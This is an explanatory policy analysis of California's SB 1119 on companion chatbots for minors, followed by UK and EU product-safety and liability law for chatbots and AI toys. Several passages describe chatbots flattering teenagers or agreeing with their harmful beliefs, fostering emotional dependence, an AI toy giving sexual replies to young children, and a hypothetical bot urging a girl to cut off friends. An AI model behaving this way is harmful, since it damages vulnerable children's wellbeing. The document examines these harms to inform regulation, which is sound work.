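OpenAI decided for itself which safety tests to run on ChatGPT for Teens and which results to publish. From 1 July 2027, California will require companies that offer companion chatbots to children to assess the risks before a release and document their findings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, along with other bills on children's use of the internet (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, makes several parts of a safety case compulsory, including evidence and outside review, but it does not require anyone to argue that the chatbot is safe enough.

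### A veto, a ballot proposal and a bill

California enacted its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). The law required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to give users they knew to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. TechNet, an industry group, says legislators removed an audit requirement from early versions of the bill after companies objected.

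*SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Newsom then vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. To comply, a company would have needed something close to an inability argument, which makers of general chatbots can rarely give. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using these chatbots, and promised to work on another bill.

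Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Their *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) included parental controls, alerts about self-harm and independent audits, whose reports would go to the state. Child-safety and civil-society groups criticised both the measure and OpenAI's part in writing it, and the sponsors halted the effort. The legislators behind SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

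### Who has to comply

The law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It keeps the 2025 definition, which depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it. *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide (Eichen and Leong, 2026), concludes that some general-purpose chatbots probably qualify, because they can remember past conversations and meet a user's social needs when prompted. The homework chatbot in the first section might qualify too. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges offer only for education or employers offer only to staff.

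An operator that excludes under-18s needs only to determine users' ages and publish an outline of how it does so. Any other operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

For an app, the operator requests a signal from the phone's operating system or app store. The signal gives one of four age brackets, based on the age entered when someone set up the account. If there is no usable signal, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General was due to finalise the detailed rules by the end of 2026. The proposed rules would accept facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

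The age signal describes the account rather than the person using the device, so the operator receives an adult signal if a 13-year-old borrows a tablet that a parent set up for an adult.

### Four kinds of harm

The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), lists four kinds of *covered harm* that a child's use of a chatbot may cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
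- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

Including psychological harm brings the law closer to the NHS's consequence scale than to the catastrophe thresholds used for frontier models. But the "reasonable child" standard is difficult to apply to a chatbot. In the invented slow-decline scenario, a girl who has quarrelled with her friends comes to believe that everyone would be happier without her. The operator might argue that the same conversations would not have severely harmed an ordinary 15-year-old. Her lawyer might reply that an operator with 200,000 teenage users should expect some of them to be depressed. If she injured herself, the "reasonable child" test would not apply, because the harm would be physical.

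The 25 June draft would have required operators to assess children's known vulnerabilities and how risks differ between age groups. Legislators removed both requirements in August.

### What the risk assessment must contain

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must document the following.

| Item | What the operator records |
|---|---|
| Results | A summary of the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" |
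| Method | A high-level description of how it evaluated the harms |
| Benchmarks and research | Citations of the public benchmarks and studies it consulted |
| Other tests | A description of tests that do not rely on public benchmarks or, if it ran none, a justification |
| Experts | Any child-safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted in developing new methods |
| Safeguards | The measures it took to "reasonably mitigate" the risks identified |

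Requiring operators to justify using only public benchmarks is a useful safeguard. SAFE-Teen, for example, stops after 20 exchanges, so an operator that relied on it alone would have to explain why it had not tested longer conversations. However, the law sets no standard for a good explanation.

The word "any" in the first item leaves some doubt about how much testing the law requires. Eichen and Leong read the law as requiring operators to evaluate the listed harms, which is the more natural reading. But an operator that had never tested for dependence could still claim that it had no results to summarise. The law also requires operators to name the experts they consulted, but doesn't require them to consult any.

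The duty to add safeguards applies only to risks "identified in the risk assessment", so an operator that overlooks a hazard has no duty to mitigate it under this provision. The homework chatbot's safety case had the same weakness, but here an operator that searches less thoroughly also has less work to do.

The draft of 17 August set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for the first assessment, but the final text mentions only new and substantially modified chatbots. A chatbot already on the market by then, such as one released in June 2027, would apparently need no assessment until its next substantial modification. Companies update chatbots so often that this may happen soon.

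Operators can use one assessment for several comparable chatbots, or reuse one written for another law if it has a similar scope. They do not have to publish the assessment. Parents get a *child safety policy*, which describes in general terms how the operator designed the chatbot to prevent the harms.

### Defaults, crises and incident reports

Some safeguards are compulsory whatever the assessment finds. By default, an operator must turn off push notifications and limit a child to one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all its chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. An earlier draft applied the one-hour limit to a "single conversation", so a teenager could have avoided the limit by opening a new chat. The final text applies it to a "single continuous usage session".

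Memory between conversations is off by default for children under 16. Operators may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from using old conversations to reinforce or extend a risky subject. The restriction does not cover information needed for a child's safety, so an operator could probably still run the hazard analysis's 30-day filter for gradual decline.

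The law also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

In a crisis, the chatbot must refer the child to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the operator decides there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent, give the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line, or both. It may not alert the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

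An operator can therefore meet the requirement without telling any adult. In the hazard analysis, a boy who disclosed abuse on a Saturday night saw a helpline number and did not call it. A one-tap connection would make calling easier, but still nobody would know about the abuse if he ignored it.

If the operator has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Megan Garcia said that Character.AI's maker had withheld her son's final messages from her. The new law does not automatically give such records to parents, but it preserves any right they already have to request them.

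Operators must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and the Attorney General must open a public complaints system by 1 January 2028. Legislators removed a requirement to publish summaries of substantiated reports and a duty to report a child's death or serious self-harm to the Attorney General within 12 hours. Under SB 243, operators will still have to send data to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027.

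### Which audit rules apply

The bill contains two versions of its section on audits. The first applies if a separate bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the second applies if it does not. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, and CIO Dive also reported that Newsom signed it. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the first version should apply.

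The version of the bill that should take effect does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version does, and the bill's official summary still mentions perjury. Under AB 1405, an auditor only has to sign a statement that the audit followed that law's rules.

The timetable and other main requirements are the same in both versions:

- An operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years.
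- After the first audit, it also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.
- Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt until 2032. A small company that makes only companion chatbots must therefore assess its risks but needs no audit for several years.

AB 1405 sets the rules on auditor independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit, or have a financial interest in the operator that would impair their judgement. Someone who worked for the operator on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

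However, these rules apply only to registered auditors, and registration does not become compulsory until 1 January 2029. Large operators with existing chatbots must finish their first audits by that date, so an unregistered auditor could carry out those audits in 2028. SB 1119 still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but the version expected to take effect does not define independence.

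The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and describes the operator's safeguards and the tests of how well they work. AB 1405 adds a useful requirement that the auditor describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence. Neither law requires the auditor to judge whether the chatbot is acceptably safe. An operator could therefore pass by following a weak policy, much as Haddon-Cave found with military safety cases.

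The public will see little of the result. The operator sends the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General may obtain the full report "for cause", with trade secrets and private information removed, but must keep it confidential. The law is weaker here than the proposal OpenAI had supported, which would have sent audit reports to the state.

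### How the acceptance criterion disappeared

The bill has contained something like an estimate of residual risk and something like an acceptance criterion, but never both at the same time. The table takes the drafts from CalMatters' text and the dates from LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

| Draft | Must the operator assess likelihood? | Limit on remaining risk | Duty to mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|
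| 25 June | Yes | None | Any child-safety risk |
| 17 August | No | No "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm | No separate duty |
| 28 August, later signed | No | None | Risks identified in the assessment |

The March and April drafts also required operators to assess how likely a covered harm was. On 17 August legislators replaced this requirement with one for a summary of test results, and added a duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk". They deleted that duty on 28 August.

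Suppose that, without safeguards, a chatbot would cause severe psychological harm to 20 of an operator's 200,000 teenage users each year, and that the operator's safeguards reduce this to 12. An acceptance criterion would determine whether 12 is tolerable. "Unreasonable risk" is vaguer than a number, but it would still have required the operator to justify the 12 remaining cases. Under the final text, the operator must show that its safeguards were reasonable but does not have to estimate either number.

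"Reasonably mitigate" partly resembles ALARP, because both require the maker to consider what more it could do. But SB 1119 has no equivalent of ALARP's "grossly disproportionate" test for when the maker may stop.

Other law may impose a limit after a child has been harmed, whereas a safety case sets the criterion before release. SB 1119 leaves existing duties in place, so parents can still sue for negligence or defective design, as Garcia did, and a jury could decide that a chatbot was unreasonably dangerous.

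Compared with a safety case, the law covers the evidence much better than the reasoning.

| Element of a safety case | Closest requirement in SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Top claim | None |
| Context | The chatbot's design, configuration and operation for child users |
| Hazard log | Four harms and 14 behaviours to prevent, but no systematic search for hazards |
| Acceptance criterion | None |
| Argument | A justification for relying only on public benchmarks |
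| Evidence | Test results, methods and records of safeguards |
| Through-life upkeep | A new assessment after a substantial modification; incident reports |
| Independent review | Audits of large operators' compliance |
| Approval before release | None |

The time limits are prescriptive, but the duty to mitigate lets the operator choose the method, as in goal-setting regulation. Unlike a British nuclear operator, a Californian chatbot operator can go ahead without submitting its assessment to anyone.

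Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent failure affected all 200,000 teenagers, the maximum would be $1 billion, though a court could award far less. Children and parents can sue over actual harm caused by failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings and some other safeguards, but not over a missing or poor risk assessment.

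### An update that makes a chatbot warmer

Suppose the operator of the invented companion chatbot wants its replies to sound warmer. The new version calls teenagers by name more often, expresses more sympathy and contradicts them less. It has no new features, so the product manager says the company doesn't need a risk assessment.

The law defines a *substantial modification* as a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This could mean that every new version counts, or only those that make a material change. Under the narrower reading, the operator has to decide whether a warmer tone materially changes the chatbot's "performance", which the law doesn't define.

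The operator can find out by testing both versions on 2,000 conversations in which a simulated teenager says that all her friends are against her. The old version agrees with her in 80 conversations (4 per cent) and the new one in 140 (7 per cent). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of much more than one percentage point. The operator should treat the update as substantial because it has changed how the chatbot handles a situation that could contribute to severe psychological harm.

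The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. But a warm reply can still challenge a mistaken belief, so the test results are a better guide to sycophancy than the chatbot's tone.

The assessment might look like this.

| Required item | Invented entry for the warmer version |
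|---|---|
| Physical and financial harm | Crisis referrals and pressure to spend money, tested on both versions |
| Psychological harm | Agreement with the harmful belief: 4 per cent before, 7 per cent after |
| Privacy and discrimination | Tests on shared accounts; error rates for teenagers from different backgrounds |
| Method | 2,000 short conversations and 100 conversations of 500 messages |
| Benchmarks and research | SAFE-Teen and studies of sycophancy |
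| Other tests | The operator's own conversations about friendship |
| Experts | Two adolescent psychologists who helped write them |
| Safeguards | Retraining that reduced agreement to 4.2 per cent |

The operator must also check the new version against the list of behaviours to prevent. A warmer chatbot is more likely to use "excessive praise or flattery", encourage emotional reliance or claim a special understanding of the child.

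After an operator's first audit, a finding of increased risk triggers another audit before release. The law does not specify whether to compare the versions before or after retraining. At 7 per cent the risk has clearly increased, but at 4.2 per cent the operator could argue that it has not. Because a more thorough test is more likely to find an increase, the rule gives operators some reason to test less.

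Tests can also miss a change that builds up over several small updates. If ten updates each raised the rate of agreement by 0.3 percentage points, it would rise from 4 to 7 per cent, but a test of 2,000 conversations could not reliably detect any single step. An operator could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed instead of the previous week's version, but the law does not require this.

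The operator's file could be complete without estimating the effect on users. Suppose 10,000 teenagers a week tell the chatbot about a quarrel with friends. If it agrees with a harmful belief 7 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent before the update, it does so in 700 of those conversations instead of 400. If the operator kept the updated version and only added a reminder to take breaks, the law would require it to document the reminder. A prosecutor and a court would decide whether the reminder was a reasonable response to 300 more such conversations a week.

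### Supporters, industry and privacy groups

The legislators who wrote the bill called it the most comprehensive set of protections for children using chatbots in the United States, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, argued that strict defaults would help parents who cannot keep up with every new control. This is a strong argument for the defaults, because they apply even if a parent does nothing, but a weaker one for the audits, because parents will never see the full reports.

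Some child-safety groups wanted a stricter bill. Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026) opposed the introduced versions of the bill and its Assembly companion unless legislators amended them. By July the institute was offering its support if legislators added elements of a New York bill, and the committee suggested a clearer ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. The August draft banned expressions of "emotional attachment", but legislators deleted that ban before the final vote and kept the one on simulated romance.

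A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the standard of psychological harm "to a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience. The standard is hard to apply, but removing psychological harm would exclude much of the danger that led to the bill. The state could instead clarify the standard by publishing examples of severe harm, much as the NHS's consequence scale distinguishes levels of psychological trauma.

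The coalition also called annual assessments impractical and warned that publishing them would make staff less candid. Legislators largely accepted both points by tying assessments to new releases and letting operators keep them private. If Greenblatt's argument about frontier models also applies here, this privacy has a drawback, because outsiders cannot challenge evidence they never see. Publishing the test results but withholding staff discussions would have partly addressed the concerns about candor and outside scrutiny.

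TechNet argued that fixed time limits do not suit every product, citing a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. It added that the limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which the bill relies on elsewhere. This criticism has some force. A two-hour cap on coursework may prevent little harm, and a 17-year-old whose parent never links an account cannot lift it. But the evidence on dependence is too weak for operators to justify many limits of their own, and regulators can at least easily check a default.

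The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost of assessments and audits. The revenue exemption spares smaller companies the cost of audits until 2032. But a small operator can harm its users as badly as a large one, and a companion app may expose each teenager to more risk than a general assistant. An exemption based on the number of child users would have matched the risk better.

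The startups also argued that an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The final wording, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", is more specific but still requires judgement. Committee staff thought the state could regulate the output of an AI acting on its own, but acknowledged that courts were only beginning to address the question.

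Privacy groups mostly wanted stronger rules. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked legislators to ban training on children's conversations. The final law forbids selling a child's personal information and allows other uses only for certain purposes, such as when necessary to "provide or maintain" the service. It does not mention training, so operators and privacy groups may disagree about whether improving the model counts as maintaining the service.

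Oakland Privacy asked for audits every two years and for protections that cover users of all ages. Legislators adopted the first proposal but not the second, which would also have reduced the need to check ages. Under the final law, adults who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to have their face scanned or show identification so that the operator can tell which users are children. An operator can avoid this by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then have a two-hour daily limit, so most operators have a strong commercial reason to check ages instead.

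## Product-safety rules for chatbots in the United Kingdom and the European Union

California requires no approval before a chatbot's release, but in November 2026 British politicians twice asked for proof of safety first. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. Two days after the report was published, 52 MPs and peers delivered a letter to Downing Street asking the government to stop the sale of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026).

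Politicians often compare AI to medicines. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer made this comparison and argued that some uses of AI should need prior approval. Air fryers are a more modest comparison. Companies test both products before selling them, but they judge the results themselves for an air fryer and need a regulator to do so for a medicine.

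### A licence or a declaration

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain applies to the MHRA for a licence. It submits laboratory results, manufacturing details and the results of trials on people, and the agency approves the medicine for particular conditions if the benefits outweigh the risks.

The maker of an air fryer needs no such permission. It analyses the risks, tests the appliance and puts the results in a technical file. The tests usually follow a published standard that limits, for example, how hot the outer surfaces may get. The maker then signs a declaration that the appliance meets the law and starts selling it. Officials may never read the file unless a complaint or a spot check leads them to ask for it.

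| | Licence, as for a medicine | Declaration, as for an air fryer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | A regulator | The maker |
| Likely evidence for a chatbot | Trials that compare users with non-users | A risk analysis and tests of the chatbot's replies |
| After a major update | The regulator reviews the change | The maker revises its own file |
| When outsiders find a bad argument | Usually before sale | Often after someone is hurt |

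A licence would require much stronger evidence about dependence and depression, but collecting it would be slow. Suppose 4 per cent of teenagers develop depression within six months, and a regulator wants to know whether a companion chatbot raises this to 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of teenagers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

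where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. With *p* = 0.045 and *d* = 0.01, each group needs about 6,900 teenagers. For a rarer harm that rises from 10 to 12 cases per 10,000, each group would need about 440,000.

During the six-month trial, the company would probably want to update its model several times, and the results would then apply to a version it no longer sold. A regulator would also need to know what the chatbot is for. Regulators tolerate a medicine's side effects because the medicine treats an illness, and the maker of a companion chatbot would have to show a comparable benefit.

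A declaration would be quicker, but it would have few standards to cite. Kelly described a prescriptive rule as someone else's safety argument, and the air fryer's maker relies on the argument of the engineers who wrote the standard. No established standard sets a tolerable level of emotional dependence, so a chatbot's maker would have to choose the tests and the pass mark. Its technical file would have little value unless it justified those choices with the reasoning of a safety case.

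Britain has neither system for chatbots in general. The AI Security Institute tests models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that it is not a regulator and that companies give it access voluntarily. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told MPs that very few rules apply to developing, selling or buying AI outside safety domains such as medicine. Some mental health chatbots count as medical devices, but the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and mental health* (2026) finds the greatest risks in systems that fall just outside that definition and that people use as if they were therapists.

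The committee's own proposals go beyond testing before release. It suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Britain has already tried to apply such a general duty to social media.

### From the workplace to the Online Safety Act

Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed that idea for the charity Carnegie UK from 2018. They compared a social network to a workplace or a public building, whose owner designs the space and controls what can happen in it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the law behind ALARP, leaves employers to work out how to protect people instead of listing every dangerous machine. Woods and Perrin wanted platforms to have a similar *duty of care*, in which each company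 would measure the harm on its service, act to reduce it, and measure again under a regulator's supervision.

The government adopted the duty of care in its 2019 white paper on online harms. But by the time Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, ministers had replaced the single duty with many specific ones, mostly about illegal content and content harmful to children. The Act still requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, wording that also appears in Britain's 1999 workplace safety regulations.

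The change matters for chatbots because Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces duties that mainly concern content. A factory inspector, by contrast, can act on a danger that no law mentions, since the employer's duty covers workers' health and safety in general.

The Act also covers only some chatbots. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of standards for products used in schools, says the Act applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A minister told MPs much the same, according to Westminster Brief's *Online safety*. Character.AI fits the first description because people could publish characters for others to use. A companion chatbot that talks only to its user and never searches the web generally falls outside the Act unless it produces pornography, for which the Act has separate rules.

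Services covered by the Act must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. They must also use highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

If the operator of the hypothetical companion chatbot adds a group chat, the product comes under the Act. If the operator removes the group chat a month later, the Act may no longer cover the product, even though its private conversations with a lonely 15-year-old have not changed.

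The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close part of this gap by making regulations that amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. They can use these regulations to extend duties to private chatbots. The 2026 Act also makes it a crime to make or supply AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. A related provision lets authorised testers check whether a model can produce such images. Testers previously risked committing an offence themselves, so developers had trouble collecting evidence on whether their models could do this.

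These rules may still not cover emotional dependence. A message encouraging someone to kill themselves could count as illegal content because such encouragement is a crime, but it is not a crime for a chatbot to write "I missed you today" every evening for a year. In the slow-decline scenario, in which a girl gradually comes to believe that everyone would be happier without her, all of the chatbot's replies could be legal.

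The Online Safety Act might cover emotional reliance on chatbots that already fall within its scope. The Act's definition of harm includes psychological harm, and its children's duties extend beyond the listed subjects to content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. A children's risk assessment must also consider features that affect how much children use the service. Ofcom could argue that thousands of affectionate messages are harmful together. The operator would reply that no particular message is harmful and that the Act regulates content, not relationships. California's law avoids this argument by explicitly requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance.

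### The rabbit and the website

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set safety rules for products, which it defines as tangible items. The rules can cover software inside an item but not software on its own. Under the Act, ministers can regulate how a plush rabbit with a built-in companion chatbot talks, but not the same chatbot on the company's website, even though it may give a child the same answers.

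The distinction made sense when dangerous products were those that burned, cut or choked people. But a conversation can cause harm without a physical object, and an older child is probably more likely to have a harmful conversation with a chatbot in a browser than with a talking toy.

The UK's Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 require makers to analyse chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards, a list that does not cover what a toy says to a child. The regulations also contain a general requirement that toys must not endanger children's health or safety. An authority could use this requirement against a toy whose conversation is harmful, but makers have no established test to show that they meet it. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, begins to fill this gap by requiring makers of digital toys to consider risks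 to children's mental health.

Mortimer describes a plush bunny sold on Amazon and eBay for children aged three and over. When a campaign group asked it innocent questions that a young child might ask, it replied with sexual material, including talk of bondage. The government said it was "urgently investigating". Campaigners say Amazon removed the toy, but one group, Set@16, says it was off sale for only about 48 hours.

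The letter's signatories want the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use powers he already has. General product safety law allows authorities to suspend sales of a suspect product while they check it, and to order its withdrawal if it proves dangerous. Stopping sales of every AI chatbot toy would go further, because it would treat the whole category as unsafe until makers proved otherwise, which is closer to how medicines are regulated than how air fryers are.

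The campaigners' tests cannot show how often such replies occur, and some results are weaker than others. In the case behind the headline of Mortimer's article, a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, which is poor evidence of what it would say unprompted. But a toy for three-year-olds does not need to be able to discuss bondage at all. A strict rule is easier to justify for toys because a toy's maker could limit it to a few hundred approved phrases and make an inability argument, which the maker of a general assistant could not.

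Even a perfect content filter would not prevent some subtler harms from AI toys. Researchers at Cambridge found that the toys can misread young children's emotions, and one toy ended a reply with "Let me know how you would like to proceed." The child may get no comfort from the toy or from an adult. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* notes that hardly anyone has studied how these toys affect early development. It recommends clearer regulation, transparent privacy policies and labels that help families choose.

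There is so little evidence that whether the toys stay on sale depends on who bears the burden of proof. Labels would leave the judgement to parents, who have less evidence than makers or regulators.

### What schools expect from suppliers

The most detailed British requirements on emotional harm apply to schools. The Department for Education updated its standards for generative AI on 19 January 2026, adding sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The Education Secretary connected the update to high-profile cases that had drawn attention to a possible link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*).

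| Concern | What the product should do | What the supplier should record or publish |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive development | Give hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Records of expert oversight; a child-development impact plan; reports of how often pupils hand their thinking to the system |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid "I think", human-like characters and attempts to build a relationship; enforce time limits that pupils cannot bypass | Each pupil's session lengths and pattern of engagement |
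| Mental health | Detect signs of distress, such as night-time use or repeated refusal to end a session; always direct the pupil to human help | A mental health crisis protocol |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, guilt, false confidence and pressure to conform | Nothing specific |

There are exceptions. For example, a language-learning product may play a character for a limited time, and a teacher may override a time limit if the product records the reason.

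These standards would have exposed pupils' dependence on the homework chatbot, the hazard missing from its log. They also provide the feedback missing from the slow-decline scenario. The product should look for patterns across a pupil's use and notify the school's safeguarding lead, a member of staff who can speak to the pupil in person. This means more surveillance of pupils and more work for the lead. In a school of 1,000 pupils, a chatbot that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them each week would send the lead 20 false alerts a week.

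The impact plan is the most promising part for anyone writing a safety case, because it must include design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. For example, a supplier could predict that after a term of getting hints from the chatbot, pupils will solve at least as many problems unaided as pupils in similar classes without it. A school could test this with an ordinary exam. Cognitive harm is easier to measure this way than dependence, because schools already measure what pupils can do alone.

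Elsewhere the standards do not set a pass mark. Filtering must work "effectively and reliably", and suppliers must complete "sufficient testing" before releasing a new version. The department expects a risk assessment for every product and evidence that the product meets the standards, but does not say how much evidence is enough. Two suppliers with very different failure rates could both consider themselves compliant.

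No one systematically checks compliance with the standards at present, and they are only guidance. The witness who described gaps in British AI regulation told MPs that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data welcomed the update to the standards but suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet them (Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*).

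The department is consulting on a certification scheme that it would run itself. The scheme would assess whether products meet safety requirements, and joining could become compulsory if too few suppliers volunteer (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). A compulsory scheme would come close to licensing for the school market. The government's position on chatbots in classrooms is less settled than the standards suggest. The standards list personal tutors and chatbots as possible uses, but the minister Paul Waugh said in November that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, 2026, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*).

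The school standards do not apply when a pupil uses a similar chatbot at home. If the chatbot harms the pupil, the family's only remaining option may be to claim compensation.

### Software as a product in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. A chatbot released earlier could still come under the new rules if a later software update substantially modifies it, because the directive's preamble treats such an update as a new release.

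Two changes to EU law matter most for chatbots. First, software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so EU law does not share the British distinction between a chatbot in a physical device and one on a website. Second, personal injury now expressly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A teenager with diagnosed depression could claim, but one who had only become lonely or lost friends probably could not.

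Liability is *strict*, so the claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the group the product is for, and the product's ability to keep learning after release.

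A company might argue that the harm came from the chatbot's words, which are information, and the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

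A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself composes the advice for a particular user. But defendants can still cite the ruling, so claimants will probably do better if they complain about design, such as a missing crisis alert. The judge in Megan Garcia's American case against Character.AI's maker similarly distinguished the app's defects from the ideas it expressed.

### A safety case in court

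Suppose the German parents of a 15-year-old girl with depression sue the operator of the invented companion chatbot, and the operator has a full safety case. Under strict liability, the evidence of careful work in it does not defeat the claim if the chatbot was defective. An operator also cannot avoid liability by defining a narrow context of use. The homework chatbot's safety case covered only pupils who had passed an age check, but a court would ask whether it was foreseeable that younger children would get past the check.

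The safety case could still help the operator show that it met the mandatory safety rules and that its safeguards worked in the conversations at issue. It could also help explain why the public should expect some remaining risk. However, the court would not have to accept the operator's acceptance criterion, and a person who suffered one of the 12 severe injuries a year predicted in the log would find little comfort in that prediction.

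The parents could learn from the document what doubts the operator had. For example, the hazard log might show that staff knew the chatbot agreed with harmful beliefs in 7 per cent of tests and released it anyway. Once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the operator refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the operator proves otherwise.

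The parents would still have to show that this defect caused their daughter's depression. In the imagined trial, the rate of depression was 4 per cent without the chatbot and 5 per cent with it. Among 10,000 users, 500 would become depressed, and 400 of them would have done so anyway. On those figures alone, the chance that the chatbot caused a given user's depression is 100 in 500, or 20 per cent. General statistics would normally support a finding of "more likely than not" only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate of depression.

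Her conversations could raise that figure a great deal, for instance if they showed that the chatbot told her to stop answering her friends a week before she stopped. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the claimant must first show that the defect or the link is likely, and a 20 per cent probability is not enough.

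Keeping a danger out of the log does not help an operator use the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects. In most countries, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the test is the state of scientific knowledge, not what the company knew. Published research already describes how a chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's beliefs, so that hazard is discoverable whether or not the operator logs it. The law is less able to deter a company from skipping tests, because a company can be ordered to disclose only the evidence it has, and one that never ran 500-message conversations has no results to hand over.

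In Britain, the same family's position would again depend on whether the chatbot came in the toy rabbit or on a website. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods and counts mental injury, so it could cover the toy. Software on a website is probably not "goods", so the family would generally have to prove negligence. The operator's safety case would help it much more in a negligence claim, because the court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care. A log showing that the operator had found a cheap safeguard and rejected it would help the family just as much.
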